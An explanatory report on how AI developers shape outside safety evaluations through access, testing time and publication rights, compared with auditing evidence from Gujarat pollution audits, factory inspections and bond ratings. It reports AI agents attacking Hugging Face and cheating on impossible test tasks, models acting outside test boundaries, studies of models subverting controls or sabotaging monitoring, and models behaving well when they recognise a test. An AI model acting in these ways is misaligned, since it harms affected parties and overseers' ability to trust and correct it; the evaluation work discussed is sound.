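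Diplomacy creates a similar difficulty when governments share results. Scale planned to let developers test a model once and send the results to safety institutes in several countries, including Britain, Japan and Kenya. This would save developers time and let other governments question a weak test. But a result showing that an American model was unusually good at hacking might alarm allies or interest American intelligence agencies. The American government could then have reasons unrelated to the developer to keep the result secret, and the public might learn less from a government-funded test than from one that a developer paid for and agreed to publish.

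## Access, time and publication rights as forms of payment

A developer that doesn't pay an evaluator still controls the evaluator's access to its models, how long the tests last and, under many contracts, what the evaluator may publish. METR accepts no money from developers, but it has disclosed that working with unreleased models and getting free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. Access, computing power, testing time and publication rights can each act as a side payment if the developer gives more of them to evaluators whose findings it likes.

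### What free access is worth

According to a Stan Ventures summary of OpenAI's policy, the company compensates outside evaluators with money or subsidised computing, and neither depends on favourable results. This rule, like a fixed fee, still leaves the company free to choose which evaluators to invite next time.

Benefits in kind can cost a developer less than they are worth to the evaluator. Suppose a developer spends $100,000 to supply computing credits with a list price of $400,000. An evaluator that would otherwise have bought them at list price saves four dollars for every dollar the developer spends. The evaluator's accounts may still show no income from the developer.

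An evaluator that loses a developer's cooperation can still test its models after release. METR lists evaluations of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 that were done without the company's involvement, and it occasionally tests other developers' released models in the same way. But this testing starts only once the public is already using the model, and the evaluator sees none of the company's internal records.

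Developers can also withdraw access without appearing to punish anyone. If a strict evaluator gets less time with the next model, the developer can blame a tight release schedule, and the evaluator cannot find out whether that is the real reason.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working under contract to METR examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for its models.

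The three researchers used most of those credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read records that were far too long for them to read themselves. Some of the agents in the incident had been running on the same model. The researchers said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they didn't notice it lying. A cash donation could have paid for a rival company's model, but OpenAI would probably have refused to share its confidential records with a competitor.

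OpenAI also controlled how fast the evaluators could work, which matters a great deal when an inquiry lasts only six days. It let them process 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit and 400 million on the third.

The agreement of July 29 limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before as a model for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The question was sensible, and the researchers found that impossible tasks in the test had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. It was also convenient for OpenAI, because outsiders had written the test. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

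OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice after they raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days over three visits. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. On the third they got a further set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. The researchers credited OpenAI with greatly strengthening their report, but it could have refused the extra access, leaving them to draw their conclusions from roughly a fifth of the records they eventually saw.

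OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version. The researchers had quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report to the company, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased others. They also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what is marked in the text.

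The researchers may have held back. They wrote in a footnote that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They nonetheless stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

This is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of future access can influence an evaluator that takes no fee. OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone. The researchers may have acted largely in the public interest, since the public learns less if developers stop inviting investigators. But a self-interested evaluator would also have reason to soften its wording to keep access, and readers can't tell the two motives apart from the published text. The footnote also doesn't show how much the wording changed. The published report still embarrassed OpenAI,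 so the researchers didn't bury the main findings. Readers could judge the effect if the researchers published the draft they wrote before receiving OpenAI's comments, with only the confidential details removed.

### Less time to find problems

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

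A short test tends to favour the developer, because evaluators have less chance to discover what the model can do. If an evaluator has a 10% chance of finding a particular danger on each working day, it has about an 88% chance of finding it within 20 days, 41% within five days and 34% within four. A developer can therefore get a milder report by shortening the test, without paying the evaluator or editing the report.

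SecureBio's disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI shortened the test for this reason. But whatever the reason, evaluators can do little about a short test, because turning down a four-day test may leave the model with no outside test in their field. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

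### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters anonymously. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, one person said.

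Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It said its right to approve reports by new firms applied while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

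Anthropic's exception has a reasonable purpose, since a firm that doesn't understand a model may misread its results. But it also puts a new firm on probation with the company it is evaluating. If Anthropic decides when the probation ends, the firm has an incentive to please Anthropic in its first few reports so that it can publish later ones freely. Anthropic could avoid this by setting the length of the probation in advance, for instance at two reports or six months, regardless of what the reports contain.

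OpenAI's description of its standard practice doesn't match all of its recent contracts. In June, METR (2026) began its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team required "review and approval" of the post because METR had received sensitive information. Lawyers might check only for trade secrets, but a communications team also protects the company's reputation.

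METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for a separate test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, which ran from July 21 to August 11. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both organisations were allowed to describe redactions in the Hugging Face inquiry, which overlapped with this test, so knowing the terms of one project could easily mislead a reader about the other.

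The monitoring report contained ways of evading OpenAI's safeguards, which was a good reason not to publish all of it at once. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before publication. A delay with a fixed end gives a developer much less influence than a right of approval, because the evaluator knows the finding will come out eventually.

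### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced pilot projects with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the four projects on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Each organisation has its own terms within these protocols.

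Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for all four organisations. The table combines the three sources, with a dash where none of them gives a term.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
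|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks; about eight more intended in 2027 | – |
| Staff access | Employees OpenAI has approved | – | Selected researchers | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers |
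| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect | – | No public results on internal-only models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |
| Payment | Computing power; fee not given | No fee under METR's policy | Computing power; fee not given | – |

On October 1, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make, including that its models never attempted subversion while the company was using them internally. Apollo argued that evaluators need deep and persistent access to verify these claims. The OpenAI pilot covers all four but gives Apollo shallower access than it wanted, because it is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons,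 according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it was unfavourable. The promise is useful but hard to enforce, because Apollo can't inspect the withheld data to check whether OpenAI's stated reason for withholding it was the real one.

Limits on access weaken reassuring findings more than alarming ones. If Apollo sees a model sabotage its own monitoring, that finding stands however few records Apollo had. But if a model did this in only one month of the past year, and Apollo could examine four months chosen at random, it would miss the incident at least two-thirds of the time. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety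 Pilot* (2026).

METR can choose what to look for within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this project was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones reported. By then, six METR employees had roughly that kind of access at Anthropic. Competition between developers could help evaluators gain access, since a company that offers less will have to explain why its rival could offer more.

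Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its work looks more like consulting than checking, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The newsletter thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible offer of that size would be far larger than any evaluation fee.

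Contact with staff is limited too. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder. She told NPR that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

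Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI if an employee makes a mistake or a careless remark, but it also lets the company block a true statement that has no other source. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits the conclusions.

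Two of the agreements do not guarantee follow-up work. Transluce's second, deeper assessment in 2027 is only a shared intention, and METR's second project depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Both organisations may therefore have to write up their first findings while still negotiating for more access. OpenAI could remove much of the pressure this creates by committing to the follow-up work with each organisation before seeing its first report.

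As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Even an evaluator with complete editorial freedom might never examine this, because the developer agreed to the scope.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post reproduced in The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

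Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. All three believed the stated reasons were a pretext and warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

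OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company said it agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluation.

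Both accounts are hard to check. OpenAI hasn't published the details of the alleged violations, and the former employees know only what they did and what the company told them. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November agreement is evidence that OpenAI did not break with METR completely, though METR got less than it had asked for.

The dismissals matter to evaluators whichever account is right. An employee who answers an evaluator's question takes a personal risk, while the evaluator gets the benefit. If employees don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, the safest response is to say less. OpenAI's list of approved employees could help those on it, because they can show they had permission to talk. Those left off may conclude they should avoid evaluators altogether.

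### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to restrict some information. A shared evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival, and a large collection of a model's raw reasoning could help a competitor imitate the model. The second risk may explain why OpenAI was willing to publish 30 excerpts but not 100. OpenAI's November protocols include cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures.

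Security is a stronger reason for developers to control how evaluators use their models, because outside testing can itself cause harm. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a test. Some hacking tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and a developer that shares a model in that state needs some control over where and how the evaluator runs it. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring system, each researcher had an escort and used a company device that never left the building.

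Publishing a finding can be dangerous too. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon might teach readers something about making one, or draw attention to the possibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure to balance this danger against the benefits of openness, such as letting other researchers repeat a study. The Forum's members are developers, but an evaluator with no ties to them would face the same problem.

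These reasons better justify withholding a recipe, a password or a training method than withholding a judgement about how dangerous a model is. But the two can overlap. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. That context could help a competitor, but it could also help explain why the agents misbehaved.

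### Disclosing what is missing

An evaluator can often disclose that a report omits something without disclosing what was omitted. Wijk and colleagues worked with OpenAI to find acceptable wording for redactions and placed a notice where they occurred. They put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets to distinguish it from the agents' own words. Before starting, they had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their engagement. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and has secured them for its own pilot.

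An evaluator that asks for publication rights after finding something serious is in a weak position, because the developer then knows what it would be agreeing to disclose.

Evaluators could make these notices more informative by including them in every report. If an evaluator always states whether it had to leave out anything important, readers can take a missing statement as a sign that something may be wrong, even if a contract forbids the evaluator from saying so. SecureBio says it follows the same principles, which build on AEF-1, in every assessment. However, the evaluator still decides which omissions count as important, and it may want to stay on good terms with the developer.

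Evidence that never reaches the evaluator is harder to disclose. Wijk and colleagues tested for missing evidence by comparing two sets of data from OpenAI. They took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and searched the records of individual agents for the action that had produced each message. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. Since both sets came from OpenAI, the comparison couldn't have exposed an omission that affected both in the same way. But it would have revealed a careless or one-sided selection of the records, and it required no further access.

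## What audits in other industries show about who pays

The METR and Redwood researchers could check OpenAI's records only against other records from OpenAI. A stronger check compares an auditor's finding with an independent measurement. Economists did this for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment is the best measured evidence of how auditors behave when they no longer depend on the companies they audit.

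### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

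They worked with the regulator to try a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants (233) entered a treatment group, and the other 240 kept the old system. For two years, auditors of the treated plants worked under new conditions:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
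- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these second, independent tests back-checks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

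Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants under the old system. These plants' auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 56%. For airborne particles, the auditors put 73% of these plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19% in that band.

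The new system cut the gap between auditors and colleges from 29 percentage points to about five, a fall of roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors putting 39% of the treated plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The improvement did not come from better auditors replacing worse ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

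The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It rarely threatened closure or cut off electricity when a plant was slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

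The fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few untreated plants with extreme readings account for part of the estimated fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, that estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

The Gujarat researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and who checked the work, all at the same plants. They had too few plants to test each change separately, so their result does not show that pooled funding alone makes auditors honest. They also expected some of the changes to fail on their own, for the reasons in the table.

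| Change | What it did | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Stopped plants from choosing or dismissing an auditor | The fee might not cover a proper audit |
| Fixed fee from a pool | Made pay independent of the result | Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor or offer side payments |
| Back-checks | Made it likelier that a false report would come to light | A reputation for leniency would still win an auditor work |
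| Accuracy bonus | Rewarded readings that matched the back-checks | Without back-checks, nobody could measure accuracy |

When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the treated plants, which had been falling, jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. Reported pollution at the other plants stayed roughly flat. The bonus therefore probably had an effect of its own, unless something else changed at the treated plants at the same time. Auditors may also have reported more accurately at untreated plants soon after a back-check, but the evidence for this is tentative.

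The experiment provides no separate evidence that auditors became more honest because a pool paid them instead of the plants. It therefore can't show that pooled money for AI evaluators would work if developers still chose the evaluator and nobody repeated the tests. The researchers also raised the pool's money themselves, so no plant could threaten to stop contributing.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more. Without back-checks, an auditor who cared only about money could have kept the increase and continued to invent readings.

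Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Factory inspections paid for by suppliers or buyers

Inspections of working conditions come closer to isolating the effect of who pays, because the same auditing company may work for the factory on one visit and for the factory's customer on another. Large brands commonly require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct covering matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these inspections, carried out by one company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared inspections of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

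Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. Team composition mattered about as much. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams reported about 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer.

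Nobody went back to count the actual violations, as the colleges had done in Gujarat, so some of the violations that seem to be missing from the reports may never have existed. Buyers also usually decided who would pay. If they tended to ask factories to pay after conditions had improved, payment by the factory would look like a cause of milder reports. Interviews gave no sign that buyers did this, but Short and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden differences and call for randomised experiments.

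They counted payments by agents, vendors and licensees together with payments by factories, because earlier research and their own interviews suggested that these intermediaries shared the factories' financial interests. An agent that helps a factory find foreign customers has little to gain from an audit that finds many violations. This is a good reason to suspect that such an intermediary would pass pressure on to auditors, but the 8% figure covers both kinds of payer and doesn't show how lenient auditors were when an agent paid.

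Buyers who paid for factory audits also relied on them to judge the risk of dealing with the factory. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a government or large customer that commissioned tests before using a model. A donor may also want an accurate report, but a bad model wouldn't harm it as directly. The supply-chain result is therefore weak evidence about whether donor funding would remove bias.

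Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The brand's auditors were also independent of the factories, and the brand could supervise them closely, so the finding does not count against independence from the party being audited. Their counterparts in AI would be a government's own testers, not a developer's internal safety team.

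Several current arrangements between developers and evaluators resemble ones that made auditors more lenient in other industries. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel review studies of private auditors and report more leniency where the auditor has a long relationship with the company or a chance to sell it other services. The finding about other services is relevant to Accenture, which sells services built on Claude. Short and colleagues also cite evidence that auditors become laxer when they face more competition. Adding AI evaluators could therefore make reports milder if developers continued to choose among them.

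### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A company that borrows by issuing bonds usually wants a high credit rating, because investors then accept a lower interest rate. The two main American rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings, but Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those years, both agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

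Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid for them. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that gave S&P more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond's credit quality was lower.

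Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after issuers began to pay them, and interprets the higher ratings as more informative. Perhaps S&P had been too harsh before, or issuers gave it better information once they were its customers. Jiang and colleagues could show that S&P's ratings had moved towards Moody's, but Moody's ratings, unlike a back-check, were not an independent measure of the truth.

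Both findings may be correct, since an agency could predict defaults better on average and still be too generous to its most profitable clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This supports the suspicion that fees had some influence, though it doesn't settle how accurate the ratings were overall.

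Investors who pay for ratings can bias them too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the paying client's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it suggests that changing who pays may replace one bias with another, and that knowledgeable readers can limit the bias.

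A rating agency's owners may also influence its ratings, even though they don't pay for particular ones. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's rated the bonds of important companies in which these two shareholders had invested more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and duration of the investments. Kedia and colleagues say that neither the companies' characteristics nor better information at Moody's explains it.

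This study measured a bias similar to the one alleged at METR, which is accused of going easy on Anthropic because its donors own Anthropic shares. It makes it more believable that investors' shareholdings can influence an evaluator, since the favoured companies weren't paying Moody's more than they paid S&P. But the two investors part-owned Moody's for a decade, whereas METR's donors do not own METR.

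### Bias that auditors do not notice

The studies of ratings and inspections measured what auditors reported, and an auditor can report too few problems without meaning to. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, an evaluator's sincere assurance that funding has never influenced its work is weak evidence, because a biased evaluator could sincerely say the same.

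The 2006 paper is theoretical, but three of its four authors later tested part of the theory in experiments, described in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). Participants were affiliated with someone who had an interest in the outcome. The affiliation influenced both their public statements and their private judgments, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Because the statements and judgments matched, Moore and colleagues infer that participants believed their own biased assessments.

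Nelson, a critic of the 2006 paper, argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a profitable system. Some of the data Nelson wanted has since come from Gujarat, and it favours reform, at least for pollution audits.

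The evidence from Gujarat is less helpful on unconscious bias. Changing auditors' incentives worked well there, probably because much of the false reporting was deliberate. An auditor who reports a result without taking a sample isn't making an honest mistake. AI evaluators are more likely to run the tests and then disagree about what the results mean, and rewards for honesty do little to correct a sincere misreading.

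### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* reports that the factory made jeans for KiK, a German discount chain. Some died behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, according to Short and colleagues. Three weeks before the fire, the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions.

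RINA, a company in Genoa, issued that certificate on August 20, according to a statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. The standard belongs to Social Accountability International, a nonprofit, and Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS) oversees RINA and the other companies that certify factories against it. Even Clean Clothes Campaign, a specialist campaign group, described the factory as certified by Social Accountability International rather than RINA.

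It is harder to establish who inspected the building. In a reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA says that it conducted the audit about two months before the fire. A certifier could say this whether it sent its own staff or hired a local firm, and a customer who saw only the certificate might not know which. Short and colleagues note that factories sometimes seek and pay for SA8000 audits themselves, but it is unclear who paid for this one.

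RINA maintains that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed by the day of the fire. This could explain a locked door, but it is less convincing for barred windows, unless the factory fitted the bars in the two months between the audit and the fire. An unannounced back-check soon after the audit might have settled the question before the fire.

RINA reviewed the case afterwards with SAAS, which had its own interest in the outcome because a serious failure by RINA would also have raised doubts about SAAS's oversight. In 2018 a coalition of eight human rights, labour and consumer organisations filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018).

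Critics also argue that the certificate itself did harm. An article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) contends that once RINA had certified the factory as safe, neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to make it safer. This is plausible, because the Gujarat plants cut their pollution when they expected accurate reports, and a reassuring certificate could weaken the incentive to improve. But this one case can't show that payment or the number of organisations involved caused the failure, since an inspector hired directly by KiK might have missed the same dangers.

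### What carries over to AI evaluation

Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution in standard units against a legal limit, so two competent people could expect to get similar readings. AI evaluators often have no agreed scale for how dangerous a model is. Without one, an accuracy bonus would reward an evaluator for agreeing with whoever rechecked the result, and both could be wrong if they used the same flawed test.

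Repeating a test is harder in AI because the second evaluator needs the developer's permission, and the developer may already have replaced the model. It could be easier in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the tests on that copy to catch invented or careless results. To catch lenient interpretation, they could also read the original transcripts without seeing the first evaluator's conclusions. Neither check would reveal dangers outside the agreed scope of the evaluation.

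Back-checks can also share a weakness with the original test. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced. But an AI model that recognised a test and behaved well for the first evaluator might do the same for the second.

Random assignment works less well in a small field. The Gujarat researchers could draw on dozens of audit firms, all trained to do the same job. If only three organisations can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, a developer has a one in three chance of drawing the most lenient, and all three know they will soon evaluate the same developer again. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. But the supply-chain auditors reported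 fewer violations at factories that a team member had visited before, so a longer assignment may reduce the independence that random assignment provides.

The developer also has powers that a Gujarat plant lacked. The plant could not choose which pollutants were measured or edit the report before it reached the regulator. A developer may limit what the evaluator tests, how long it has and what it can publish, and none of the four changes in Gujarat would prevent that. Accurate reports might also have less effect on developers. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was likely to punish them, whereas a developer that faces no penalty can publish a bad result and release the model anyway.

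The size of the Gujarat effect is a poor guide to how much the same reforms would change AI evaluation. Many of the pollution auditors were selling reports for less than the measurements cost. An AI evaluator that actually runs its tests has less false reporting to correct, so the reforms would probably change its findings less. The supply-chain study may be a better guide to a field where auditors mostly carry out their audits, but its 8% figure comes from counting violations on a checklist, and AI evaluators have more room for judgement.

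None of these studies examined AI evaluators. To measure how much the source of payment affects AI evaluators' findings, researchers would need two groups of evaluations that differed only in who paid, and an independent check of both.

Detecting a small bias takes more evaluations than detecting a large one. Given the variation between inspections that Short and colleagues found, a simple comparison of unrelated factories would need roughly 1,400 inspections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 violations. About 40 independent readings in each group would be enough to detect a gap in false reports as large as Gujarat's. A few years of back-checks on AI evaluations could therefore expose gross dishonesty, but a bias of a few per cent could go undetected for much longer.

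## Independence and disclosure rules for evaluators

Researchers can't compare evaluations by payer unless evaluators disclose who paid. The standards and laws adopted or proposed by late 2026 mainly cover direct dealings between a developer and its evaluator. They work less well when the money goes through a donor, a consulting group or a prime contractor.

### AEF-1 and a completed disclosure

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. NPR reports that it includes a list of questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest, and that evaluators can publish their answers. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes the requirements under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

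AEF-1 doesn't prohibit evaluators from taking developers' money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test, accepts no funding for other tests, and discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. It refuses any funding that depends on the results and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. Developers can have confidential information redacted but have no authority to remove unfavourable results.

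SecureBio's completed disclosure for GPT-6 Astra shows the benefit of a standard form. It set SecureBio's testing time beside the much longer period that AEF-1 says is often necessary, so readers could see that the test was short. SecureBio's earlier report on GPT-5.5 includes information that readers could not have worked out from the scores. It gives the exact dates of access and states that a filter for biological content was switched off throughout, and that SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the model's safeguards.

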